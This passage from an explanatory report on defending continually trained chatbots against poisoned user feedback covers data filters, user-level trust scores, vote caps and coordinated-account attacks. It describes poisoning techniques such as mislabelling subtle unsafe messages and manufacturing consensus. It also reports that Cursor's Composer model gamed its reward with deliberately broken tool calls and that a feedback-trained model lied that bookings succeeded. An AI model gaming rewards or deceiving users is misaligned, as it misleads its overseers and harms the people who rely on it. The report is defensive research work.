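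The result depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Using the model before any fine-tuning, removing half of the poison would have meant deleting 22.4% of the data. After six passes, it would have meant deleting 53.2%, which is no better than deleting examples at random. A model assigns low probability to most examples until it has trained enough, but it learns the poison if it trains too long.

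*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a similar failure against an attack that taught Llama-7B to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples. The model had been trained for six passes, the point at which Wan and colleagues also found the method useless. Refusals are also easy for a model to learn, so their loss falls quickly.

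Wan and colleagues found that stopping the training early could work about as well as filtering. After two passes instead of ten, the poisoned model misclassified 21.4% of the negative texts containing the name, though its ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. Early stopping doesn't require the operator to identify any poisoned examples, but the model also learns less from the honest ones.

Filtering by loss is particularly ill-suited to dialogue-based learning because operators retrain on recent conversations partly to teach the chatbot things it doesn't know. New slang, recent events and unusual questions can all have high losses, so deleting high-loss examples removes some of the most useful ones. The filter can also miss some attacks. In the vote attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, for example, the false answers would not have had high losses, because the attacker's prompts already produced them most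 of the time.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on systems that update their weights during a chat. In its tests, screening users' queries flagged every attack sequence, but a detector that checked whether the updates had made harmful answers more probable missed all the successful attacks on the one model it was tested on.

### Polite falsehoods and unsafe code

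A toxicity classifier learns to separate abusive text from acceptable text, so it gives the sentence "The stock index fell by a third this morning" the same score whether it is true or false. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the filter would delete more honest but angry messages long before it rejected a calm statement like this one.

More general filters can fail for the same reason. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private data from a model's training set using poisoned examples that read like ordinary questions and answers. The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example for quality, relevance and safety. Most of the configurations they tested found no poisoned examples.

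Harmless-looking examples can also weaken a model's refusals when there is no attacker. *DataShield* (2026) attributes this to ordinary fine-tuning making models more willing to comply with requests, even though they can still recognise harmful ones. It proposes a filter that flags a training example if it shifts the model's internal activity in the direction associated with compliance. Such a filter could find innocently worded examples that weaken safety, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

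Code is easier to check than most factual claims because some flaws follow recognisable patterns. Source code scanners can look for flaws such as the missing certificate check in the vote attack, and an operator could run one on every answer containing code before training on it. Flaws that depend on what a program is supposed to do, such as showing one customer another customer's records, are much harder to find automatically.

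To check facts, a filter would have to pick out the claims in an answer and compare them with a source that users can't edit. This is feasible for well-documented subjects, such as the boiling point of water or the date of an election. It is harder for small companies, private people and recent events, which reliable sources may not cover. An operator could hold back examples about recent events until reliable reports appear, but the chatbot would then be slower to learn about them.

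## Screening by the user's record

A content filter judges each message separately, even if the same account has already sent ten insults. A user-level filter considers that history. It helps most against people who misbehave openly and often, and least against people who send only subtle harmful messages or hide a few bad messages among many good ones.

Ju and colleagues designed and compared several user-level filters. In their experiments, the operator trains a classifier on messages that simulated users have labeled safe or unsafe. A wrong label has much the same effect as a hostile vote, because it trains the model to accept something it should reject, or the reverse.

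### Finding labels that don't fit

The operator doesn't know which labels are wrong, so the filters look for labels that a model trained on other messages would not have predicted. The procedure is called cross-validation:

1. The operator splits the training messages into several groups.
2. For each group, the operator trains a classifier on all the other groups.
3. That classifier predicts the labels of the messages in the group it hasn't seen.
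4. The operator compares the predictions with the users' labels and treats each disagreement as a sign that the user's label may be wrong.

Holding back each group matters because a model can memorise a wrong label it was trained on and then reproduce it.

The simplest filter removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Another removes all messages from any user whose share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. A combined filter removes the worst users and then any remaining messages whose labels disagree with the prediction.

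A user's record is informative because the model's mistakes tend to average out over many messages. Suppose the model is right about 90% of messages and its mistakes are independent. It would disagree with about a tenth of an honest user's labels, and a filter that removes single messages would discard those labels. A filter that instead removes users when the model disagrees with at least five of their ten labels would remove only 0.16% of honest users, but about 98% of hostile users who give wrong labels 80% of the time.

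A less accurate model makes this rule much less reliable. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the rule catches 87% of the hostile users but also removes 15% of the honest ones. In cross-validation, the model learns from the same labels it is meant to check, so hostile users weaken the filter as well as the final classifier.

The last method is a soft score that mixes a message's own trust score with those of the user's other messages. The trust score of a message *x* is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label:

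$$f(x)=y\,p+(1-y)(1-p)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the user labelled the message unsafe and 0 if they labelled it safe, and *p* is the model's probability that it is unsafe. If *g* is the average trust score of the same user's other messages, the combined score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g$$

The operator chooses the weight α and removes every message whose score falls below a threshold.

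### Users who give wrong labels

Ju and colleagues tested the filters on a benchmark they call SafetyMix. They kept the training set small to make the task hard. Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per user, so there were roughly 20 users, half of them hostile. The classifier had 128 million parameters.

They then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 100 of them unsafe. The reported error rate is the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%.

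In the main experiment, hostile users gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 80 of the 200 labels were wrong. The table uses these counts and each filter's reported precision and recall to estimate how many wrong and correct labels the filter left in the training set.

| Filter | Error rate | Wrong labels left | Correct labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 80 | 120 |
| Removing single messages | 19% | 26 | 79 |
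| Removing whole users | 23% | 25 | 93 |
| Removing users, then messages | 12% | 14 | 63 |
| Soft score | 15% | 4 | 50 |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 0 | 120 |

The combined filter did best, although nearly half of the messages it removed had honest labels (its precision was 54%). The soft score left the fewest wrong labels but also the fewest correct ones, which may be why its error rate was higher. Removing messages with suspicious labels gave an error rate of 19%, compared with 23% for reversing the labels.

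Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the honest data lost with each removed user. That explanation conflicts with the estimates in the table, where removing whole users leaves more correct labels. The averages may hide large differences between runs, because with only about ten hostile users, the filter might remove most of them in one run and few in the next.

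The combined filter also reduced the error rate to between 8% and 11% for four other types of hostile or careless user, including those who labelled everything safe. When all users were honest, it raised the error rate only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

### Subtle messages marked safe

The filters failed against gaslight trolls, the hostile users who most closely imitated normal ones. These trolls sent only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

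| Filter | Precision | Recall | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21% |
| Removing single messages | 29% | 12% | 31% |
| Removing whole users | 100% | 63% | 38% |
| Removing users, then messages | 68% | 63% | 28% |
| Soft score | 22% | 7% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Every filter in the table produced a worse classifier than training on unfiltered data. Soft bootstrapping, an example-level method that mixes the users' labels with the model's own predictions during training, had an error rate of 21%, the same as no defence.

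The model learns what counts as a correct label from the users' own labels, including the hostile ones. When hostile users flip labels at random, about 60% of the labels are still right, and the correct labels cover the same kinds of message as the false ones, so the model can learn the right answers and disagree with the hostile users. Gaslight trolls, however, are the only users who send subtle unsafe messages, so every such message in the training set is labeled "safe". Cross-validation doesn't help, because the groups used for training contain the same false labels as the group held back, and the model learns to agree with the trolls.

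When set to remove single messages, the filter then deleted about 29 honest messages and only about 12 of the roughly 100 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the training set rose from 50% to about 55%.

The result of removing whole users is harder to explain. This filter deleted almost two thirds of the poisoned messages and no honest ones, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that a lack of correctly labelled subtle messages is part of the problem, but they were also lacking without a filter. A possible cause is the validation set, which was used to decide when to stop training and which thresholds to use. It contained only 24 messages, and hostile users had labelled some of them. An operator who compared these filters by precision and recall would have chosen the one that produced the worst classifier.

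Half of the benchmark's users are hostile, which makes it harsher than a public service in this respect. Honest users of a real service would probably send some subtle unsafe messages and label them correctly, and they might outnumber the attackers. The researchers did not test gaslight trolls at lower proportions, so it is unknown how many honest examples the filters would need. An operator could also supply the missing examples by paying trusted people to label subtle messages.

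### The BlenderBot 3 conversations

A filter does better when its model is trained on data that users can't change. Ju and colleagues tested this on the 527 BlenderBot 3 messages that crowdworkers had judged. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its author had marked it safe, as a gaslight troll would.

An existing safety classifier scored each message. For several values of α, filtering by the soft score identified poor messages better than filtering by the classifier's score alone. This was the opposite of the SafetyMix result for gaslight trolls, probably because other people had labelled the classifier's training data, and because rude users often sent more than one recognisably rude message.

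Many of the poor messages in the test were off topic or made no sense, which a safety classifier isn't designed to detect. Each conversation had only six or seven messages, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the filtered data. The result supports using a person's other messages to find rude ones, but provides little evidence about careful attackers.

Xu and colleagues used a user-level filter in an actual update when they trained BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. A reward model trained on 94,428 user votes was 80.7% accurate, and removing users whose votes disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions raised that to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 judgements by crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user votes raised that only to 89.2%. Using trusted judgements improved accuracy far more than filtering user votes did, though those judgements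 also cost more.

The team also discarded replies that had passed the reward model if the user had written unsafe messages in the conversation. They don't report how much this helped. The filter probably removed some good data, because votes were informative even in adversarial conversations. In those conversations, crowdworkers rated 80.9% of liked replies as good, compared with 76.6% of replies without a vote.

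### When a good record hides a bad message

The soft score catches repeat offenders but can also help a patient attacker. Suppose the operator gives equal weight to a message and the user's other messages, and removes anything scoring below 0.5.

| User | Message's own score | Average of the user's other messages | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat offender | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Removed |
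| Patient attacker | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.675 | Kept |

The record correctly counts against the repeat offender's message, which would have passed on its own score. But nine or ten pleasant messages are enough to get the patient attacker's message through, even though it would have failed on its own. With an average of 0.95, this attacker could get through any message that scores at least 0.05.

The operator can close this gap by letting a user's record count only against a message. A message would then have to pass on both its own score and the combined score, so the filter would remove both messages in the table. The combined filter in SafetyMix is similar, since a message must pass checks on both its author and its label. The stricter rule deletes more honest messages, and it still lets through a false but polite message that scores well by itself.

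The formula for the soft score is worth checking before implementing it, because the published descriptions conflict. In the version above, α = 1 ignores the user's record and α = 0 ignores the message. But Ju and colleagues also write that α = 0 turns the method into filtering by single messages, which contradicts their formula. Shuster and colleagues instead define the score as the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores. This definition is consistent with the remark about α = 0, since setting α to 0 leaves only the message's own score.

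Whether the scores of a user's other messages are summed or averaged matters for security. The scores are never negative, so a sum can only grow as the user sends more messages. With α at 0.5, ten other messages that each score 0.2 add 1 point to the score of the next one. If the threshold stayed at 0.5, a hostile user could pass by sending a lot of bad messages. Averaging avoids this because sending more messages doesn't in itself raise the average.

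A new account has no other messages to average, so the operator has to choose a starting score. A generous one lets an attacker avoid a bad record by opening another account, while a strict one excludes honest new users.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, starts each agent with a trust score of 0.667 and adjusts it as evidence accumulates. In one test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations. The system apparently gives more weight to bad behaviour, since half of the agent's record was good and simple counting would have left the score near 0.5.

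That agent could do harm while its score was still falling. An operator who retrains in batches can avoid part of this problem by scoring each user's whole record at the end of the cycle, before training. Bad behaviour in the last week then counts against messages from the first week. Scoring the whole record can't undo the effect of messages that have already trained an earlier model.

### Limits on each account

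An operator can also limit how much any account contributes to an update, whether or not the account looks suspicious. If an attacker needs *N* votes and each account counts at most *m* times, the number of accounts required is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If 100 votes are needed, which was enough to spread false financial news in one simulation, and each account counts five times, the attacker needs 20 accounts. With one vote per account, the attacker needs 100.

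This formula is part of a cost model by Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025). *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* studies Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An attacker's total cost is the number of accounts times the price of each, plus the cost of casting the votes and a fixed cost for preparation. Without defences, one account can cast every vote, and the paper estimates that the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it for software that recognises which model wrote an answer.

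Someone attacking a chatbot's training data doesn't need that software, so accounts would be the main expense. For another voting system, an account with a verified phone number was estimated to cost $3 a month. At that price, 20 accounts would cost $60 a month and 100 would cost $300. A cap is therefore a good defence against one angry person with a few accounts, but it won't stop an organisation with a modest budget.

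Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on normal behaviour, for example by setting it at the median number of actions per user. An operator that retrains a chatbot can set a stricter cap than a website can, because it doesn't have to limit what users do. Users can vote as often as they like, while the operator trains on only five randomly chosen votes from each. Users wouldn't notice the cap, and attackers can't see which votes were used.

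A tighter cap on each user's votes about a single subject would restrict honest users even less. Most people seldom cast five votes about one company, while someone planting a false claim has to vote on the same subject repeatedly. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system where coding agents and people rate stored pieces of advice. Each identity gets one vote per piece of advice.

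That system also damps the effect of early votes. It mixes the share of upvotes, *R*, with a neutral starting value of 0.5:

$$B=\frac{vR+0.5\,m}{v+m}$$

Here *v* is the number of votes, and *m*, now the weight of the starting value, is 10 for votes by agents and 3 for votes by people. In one example, three upvotes from agents and one from a person raise a piece of advice from 7.0 to 7.71 on a ten-point scale. The damping weakens as votes accumulate. With *m* at 10, 30 upvotes and no downvotes raise *B* from 0.5 to 0.875, so this method protects against a few hasty votes but not against a large group of accounts.

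### Accounts that work together

An attacker with many accounts can keep each one within the limits, so the operator has to look for patterns across accounts. The best evidence on how such groups of accounts behave comes from Community Notes, X's system in which users write notes to correct misleading posts and other users rate those notes.

Community Notes shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The central part of the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

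$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

where μ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that mostly reflects political opinion. The remaining term, $i_n$, is high only when users at different positions like the note. A note needs a value of about 0.40 to appear.

An account's position depends entirely on its past ratings, so an attacker can choose the position by choosing the ratings. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a particular position. The accounts spread over most of the normal range. A group of them could then rate one note as helpful, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as support from both sides.

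Among notes scoring below the median, 7.0% needed fewer than ten ratings from such accounts to pass the threshold, and 10.7% needed fewer than ten from accounts with more extreme positions. Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost at $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers. These results apply only to the central algorithm, and X also uses other safeguards. The researchers ran the attack on published data, not on the live service.

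The attack shows how an attacker can manufacture a good record as well as a bad one. Several of the safeguards at X could also suit a chatbot:

- X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. An attacker who reuses accounts to save money makes this pattern easier to see.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and delays a note that no longer passes.
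- It asks a random sample of users to rate a note and compares their ratings with everyone's. If the sample includes 1% of users, the attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence on it.

Random sampling is promising because the operator doesn't need to recognise the attacker. A chatbot operator could ask for votes on randomly chosen answers and compare those votes with the ones people volunteer. If volunteers approve of a claim about a company far more often than the sampled users do, the operator can leave that subject out of the update.

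Accounts that vote alike are harder to find on a chatbot than on Community Notes, where many people rate the same note. Each chatbot user normally votes only on the answers they receive, so the operator would first have to group similar questions and answers, and then look for accounts that keep appearing in the same unusual groups. Near-identical prompts, or several new accounts asking about the same obscure subject, would be useful signs, but neither proves an attack, because a news story can also send thousands of people to the same question.

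Attackers can evade detection by behaving like other users. For Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues calculated how probable each person's votes would be for a normal user and flagged the least probable 1%. This exposed attackers who voted at random whenever the model they wanted to promote was absent, but not those who followed the public rankings in those votes. Adding noise to the published rankings made the copying detectable but the rankings less accurate.

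A 1% threshold also flags about 1% of honest users, or 10,000 people on a service with a million voters. An operator can reasonably leave flagged users' votes out of one update, but shouldn't close their accounts because of the flag.

Removing coordinated votes can leave few or no others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public reputation system for AI agents and identifies groups of reviewers whose accounts shared a source of funds. Removing their feedback usually left an agent with no score, rather than a different one, because it had no other valid reviews. If the same happens to a chatbot's votes on an obscure subject, the operator should skip that subject rather than restore the suspicious votes.

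### Training that takes the voter into account

The operator can estimate how far to trust each rater during preference tuning, instead of removing suspicious raters beforehand. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a method for this that needs only an identity number for each rater. It gives weight to reliable raters, ignores those who choose at random, and reverses the verdicts of those who are consistently wrong, since someone who always prefers the worse answer still reveals which one is better.

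In simulated robot-control tasks, this method learned good behaviour in cases where giving every rater equal weight failed. The experiments did not include chatbots, where ignoring a hostile user's votes is safer than reversing them. An attacker who knew about the method could vote wrongly on ordinary answers until the system started reversing that account's votes, then downvote a false claim, which the system would count as approval.

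A per-account cap could make another defence more practical. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a trimming method that needs an upper limit on the number of false verdicts. If the operator counts at most five verdicts per account and expects no more than 20 hostile accounts, that limit is 100. The operator still has to guess the number of hostile accounts, but this is easier to estimate than the number of false verdicts without a cap.

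*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who exaggerate to pull a model towards their own opinions. According to the paper, standard training implicitly combines preferences like a Borda count, an election in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points. A voter can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. The paper proposes a training method that reduces what raters can gain from this kind of misreporting, without paying them to be honest.

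A strategyproof method wouldn't stop the attack with false financial news. It gives people a reason to report what they really want, and a hostile user wants the chatbot to repeat the false claim. The method may be more useful for disputes between honest groups with different opinions.

### What the records cost honest users

Linking messages and votes to an account makes the training data more sensitive, because a year of one person's conversations can reveal far more than the same messages mixed with everyone else's.

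An operator can reduce the risk by storing only a pseudonym and a few totals, such as the number of messages sent and the number that failed a filter, and deleting the link to the message text after each update. These totals would be enough for a basic trust score, but not for rescoring old messages with a better classifier or finding accounts that asked about the same subjects. Deleting the totals as well would protect users further, but every attacker would then start each cycle with a clean record.

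Meta asked BlenderBot 3 users to agree to the release of their conversations for research, and a tick box let them withhold individual conversations. The team also removed identifying details, such as names and addresses, before training.

Stronger identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, but they also reduce users' privacy. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a service differently once they have to log in, so the conversations the operator collects may be less candid. Selvam and colleagues note that stricter checks on phone numbers or account age would exclude some legitimate contributors.

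User-level filters can also magnify a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier often misreads a dialect as rude, a filter that removes whole users may delete everything its speakers wrote, rather than just the misread messages. People who frequently correct the chatbot face a similar risk because they vote against the model when it is wrong. Before deleting a user's data, the operator should have someone read a sample from the rejected accounts, including some rejected only for disagreeing with the model.

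## Choosing what to learn from users' reactions

Users who don't vote on an answer may still react to it by keeping or deleting the code it contains, saying thanks, complaining or leaving. An operator who trains on these reactions has to decide which ones indicate a good answer. If the operator mistakes a failure for a success, training makes the model more likely to fail in the same way, and the next update cycle starts from that worse model.

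The choice of what to learn from can matter more than the training method, because any method that reinforces accepted answers also reinforces any bad answers that were accepted. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran nightly updates on small models for periods of two weeks to a year. On simulated shopping tasks, with all four adapter designs, models that judged their own work improved and then declined. Models that learned only from verified successes kept their gains.

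### What reactions reveal

Users rarely express clear approval. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that only 1% were positive. About 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

The absence of a reaction is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the answer. Some answers prompt reactions more often than others. People probably copy code more often than advice, so an operator who counted copying as approval would favour code for reasons unrelated to its quality.

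Complaints are more informative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on that feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Some complaints are unjustified, such as objections to a correct refusal, so an operator who trained on every complaint could teach the model to refuse too little.

Because approval is rare, hostile users can supply a large share of it, as they can with votes. If 1% of a million follow-ups are positive, about 100 false thank-you messages would make up 1% of the positive follow-ups.

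### Learning from the next message

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues use to train on follow-ups doesn't require the operator to sort reactions into good and bad. It gives each token $y_i$ of an answer a score:

$$A_i=\log\frac{M_\theta(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{M_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation before the answer and *o* is the user's next message. Training reinforces tokens with positive scores and penalises those with negative scores. For example, if a complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, $A_i$ is about −1.39. When the user changes the subject, the two probabilities are usually close, so the model learns very little.

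Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of about 14,000 conversations. One was a random sample from WildChat. The other came from WildFeedback, which keeps only the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for corrections.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) |
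|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Conversations with feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |

Choosing conversations with feedback nearly doubled the gains on the first two tests and turned a small loss in maths and coding into a gain.

Results also differed by training method. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval with this method, but fell to 18.9 when the researchers simply fine-tuned it on the chatbot's answers in the same dataset. However, simple fine-tuning treats every answer as a good example, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had also written some of the answers. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of training on bad examples.

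Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method does not by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals. Their mathematical analysis helps explain this by showing that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model to give whatever answers the current user wants, and a hostile user may want harmful ones. If that user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the model accepts this, training makes the correct answer less likely. The researchers suggest that the prompt containing the user's reaction could also include principles for interpreting it.

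The method can also change a model's behaviour quickly. In one simulation, a user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. Such quick change is useful for a personal assistant, but risky if a hostile user can influence a shared model as easily. The simulation had only one user, so it doesn't show how much honest users would counteract a hostile one.

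### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns continuously from users' replies in production. Some research systems also do this, including *OpenClaw-RL* (2026). Others, such as the one in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), have learned only from a fixed set of conversations.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe an update cycle of about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post to March 2026, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also says that the company releases improved versions several times a day. The cycle works as follows:

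1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the reactions into rewards, which are numerical scores for Composer's behaviour.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to earn higher rewards.
4. Cursor tests the new model and releases it if it finds no significant decline.

Short cycles keep the data recent, so the model in training is nearly the same as the one users reacted to. With older data, training could more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

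In tests with users, Cursor measured a 2.28% increase in edits that stayed in the user's code and a 3.13% decrease in dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor's Composer model also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor's post doesn't give the number of users or the margin of error. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups also help determine the training rewards. The gains therefore show that training improved those signals, but they aren't an independent measure of code quality.

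Composer also learned to earn better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. If the model has a 30% chance of success, attempting the task scores −0.4 on average, so it does better by making a broken call and having the example discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Other filters that discard examples could create the same incentive if the model can learn what triggers them.

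In another case, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring the model and changed the reward before the editing rate collapsed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users, because people trying to get work done notice when the model cheats. But users may not see the problem. A programmer, for example, may keep code that lacks a security check because it runs correctly. The post does not discuss hostile users, who might keep such code on purpose.

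### Earlier experiments with simulated feedback

Training on user feedback can make a model deceptive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error.

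In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage it in those users while giving the others appropriate advice, much as if someone had planted a backdoor.

Filtering the training data helped in some cases but could also make the harm subtler. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues list deliberate poisoning as a possible source of bad feedback, but these simulated users rewarded harm because they were vulnerable or lacked information, not to damage the model.

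### Nightly updates for up to a year

Kongsilp's experiments are more relevant to repeated updates, but they come from a single-author preprint and cover only small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.

Each of the 127 runs simulated an assistant that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter at night. A judge decided which attempts became lessons (examples for that night's training). The judge could be the true outcome, a rule or a model. Training also replayed recent lessons, so a bad one could affect the assistant for several nights.

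Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The assistant searched for a product and bought it, and received a score between 0 and 100 for how well the purchase matched the request. Kongsilp counts an attempt that scores below 50 as a failure. In the first experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had these average scores on held-out tasks after 14 days:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score |
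|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves had improved greatly by day 7, but scores in all nine of these runs had fallen by day 14. In a separate experiment, five self-judging models that also read the user's words ran for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14, and was 5 at the end of the year. A model that learned from the true outcome scored 61 on day 365, but this was only one run.

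Other differences in training may explain part of the gap. Assistants trained with the other judges could retry failed tasks and received preference tuning on successful retries, while assistants that learned from the true outcome had neither the retries nor the tuning.

The WebShop results also measure a narrow skill, completing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of test tasks, and in the rest it usually ran out of steps first. After 14 days of learning from the true outcome, it bought something in 99% of tasks, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a WebShop run collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying.

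### Mistaking thanks for success

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions. It received the request and the reaction but not the assistant's work, and it stayed fixed throughout each run so that the assistant's training couldn't change it.

An early version of the reader worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. A later, lenient version was used with simulated users who behaved more like real people, and it sometimes mistook politely giving up for success. For example, after the assistant had bought nothing, it gave the highest possible score to a user's reply of "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

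Three of the five runs with the lenient reader collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14. Kongsilp then changed the training so that a long attempt counted no more than a short one and the assistant waited for five new lessons before it trained, but two of five runs still collapsed.

A stricter reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the lenient reader. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% against the lenient reader's 70%.

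With the strict reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 62.8 average of runs that learned from the true outcome. These four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. The fifth run collapsed after it learned, on the first night, from one conversation in which the user politely gave up.

Bad lessons don't explain this decline well, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those four runs were failures. The assistants received only about two lessons a day, while those that learned from the true outcome received 20 or 21. Too few lessons may have caused the decline, but some runs in an earlier experiment had even fewer and held their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests giving only two lessons a day to an assistant that learns from the true outcome, which would test whether too few lessons caused the decline.

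The WebShop results may also make the strict reader look better than it is. Kongsilp built it after seeing the lenient reader fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the give-up quoted above.

### When users can't see the result

A reader that interprets users' reactions perfectly can still learn the wrong thing if the users are mistaken. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the assistant changes bookings, orders and phone plans. The customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the assistant had made the right changes.

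The strict reader accepted 444 conversations, but only 89 of them were successes. In the other 80%, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer asked the assistant to cancel several flights and said everything was perfect, although the assistant had not completed the task.

After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from true successes, the rate fell to 13%. With three runs of each kind, this difference could be due to chance. The gap was clearest on airline tasks, where the model succeeded 35% of the time after learning from true successes and 2% after learning from customers' reactions.

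An uneven mix of subjects may explain why performance declined even when the lessons were correct. About three quarters of the lessons concerned airlines, and performance rose on airline tasks but fell on retail and phone tasks. An operator should therefore check which subjects the accepted examples cover, as well as how many are correct.

### How errors build up

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop runs, the assistants that learned from a larger share of failures generally ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Without the runs that learned from the true outcome, it was −0.61.

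Kongsilp calls this result partly circular, because an assistant that has already collapsed mostly fails, which leaves it little but failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since the assistants started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, the assistant learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that assistant never learned from any attempt.

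A simple calculation shows how a judge with constant error rates can make a decline worse. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, *a* the share of successes the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures it accepts. The share of lessons that are failures is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f+sa}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 12% of successes and 1% of failures. If the model succeeds on 60% of its tasks, about 5% of the attempts it learns from are failures. That share rises to 32% when the model succeeds on 15% of its tasks, and to 80% when it succeeds on 2%. The share rises because the judge has fewer successes to accept, not because it has become less accurate.

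A judge that worked well on last month's model may let through a much larger share of failures from a worse model. An operator should therefore recheck a sample of accepted examples in every update cycle, especially for a new model or a difficult task.

Frequent updates also leave less time for these checks. Fourteen updates take two weeks at one per night, but less than three days on Cursor's fastest schedule. But Cursor uses far larger batches and tests each model before release, so a single mistaken approval should matter much less in its updates.

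### Hostile users who pretend to be satisfied

None of Kongsilp's simulated users was hostile. What the experiments suggest about deliberate attacks is therefore inference.

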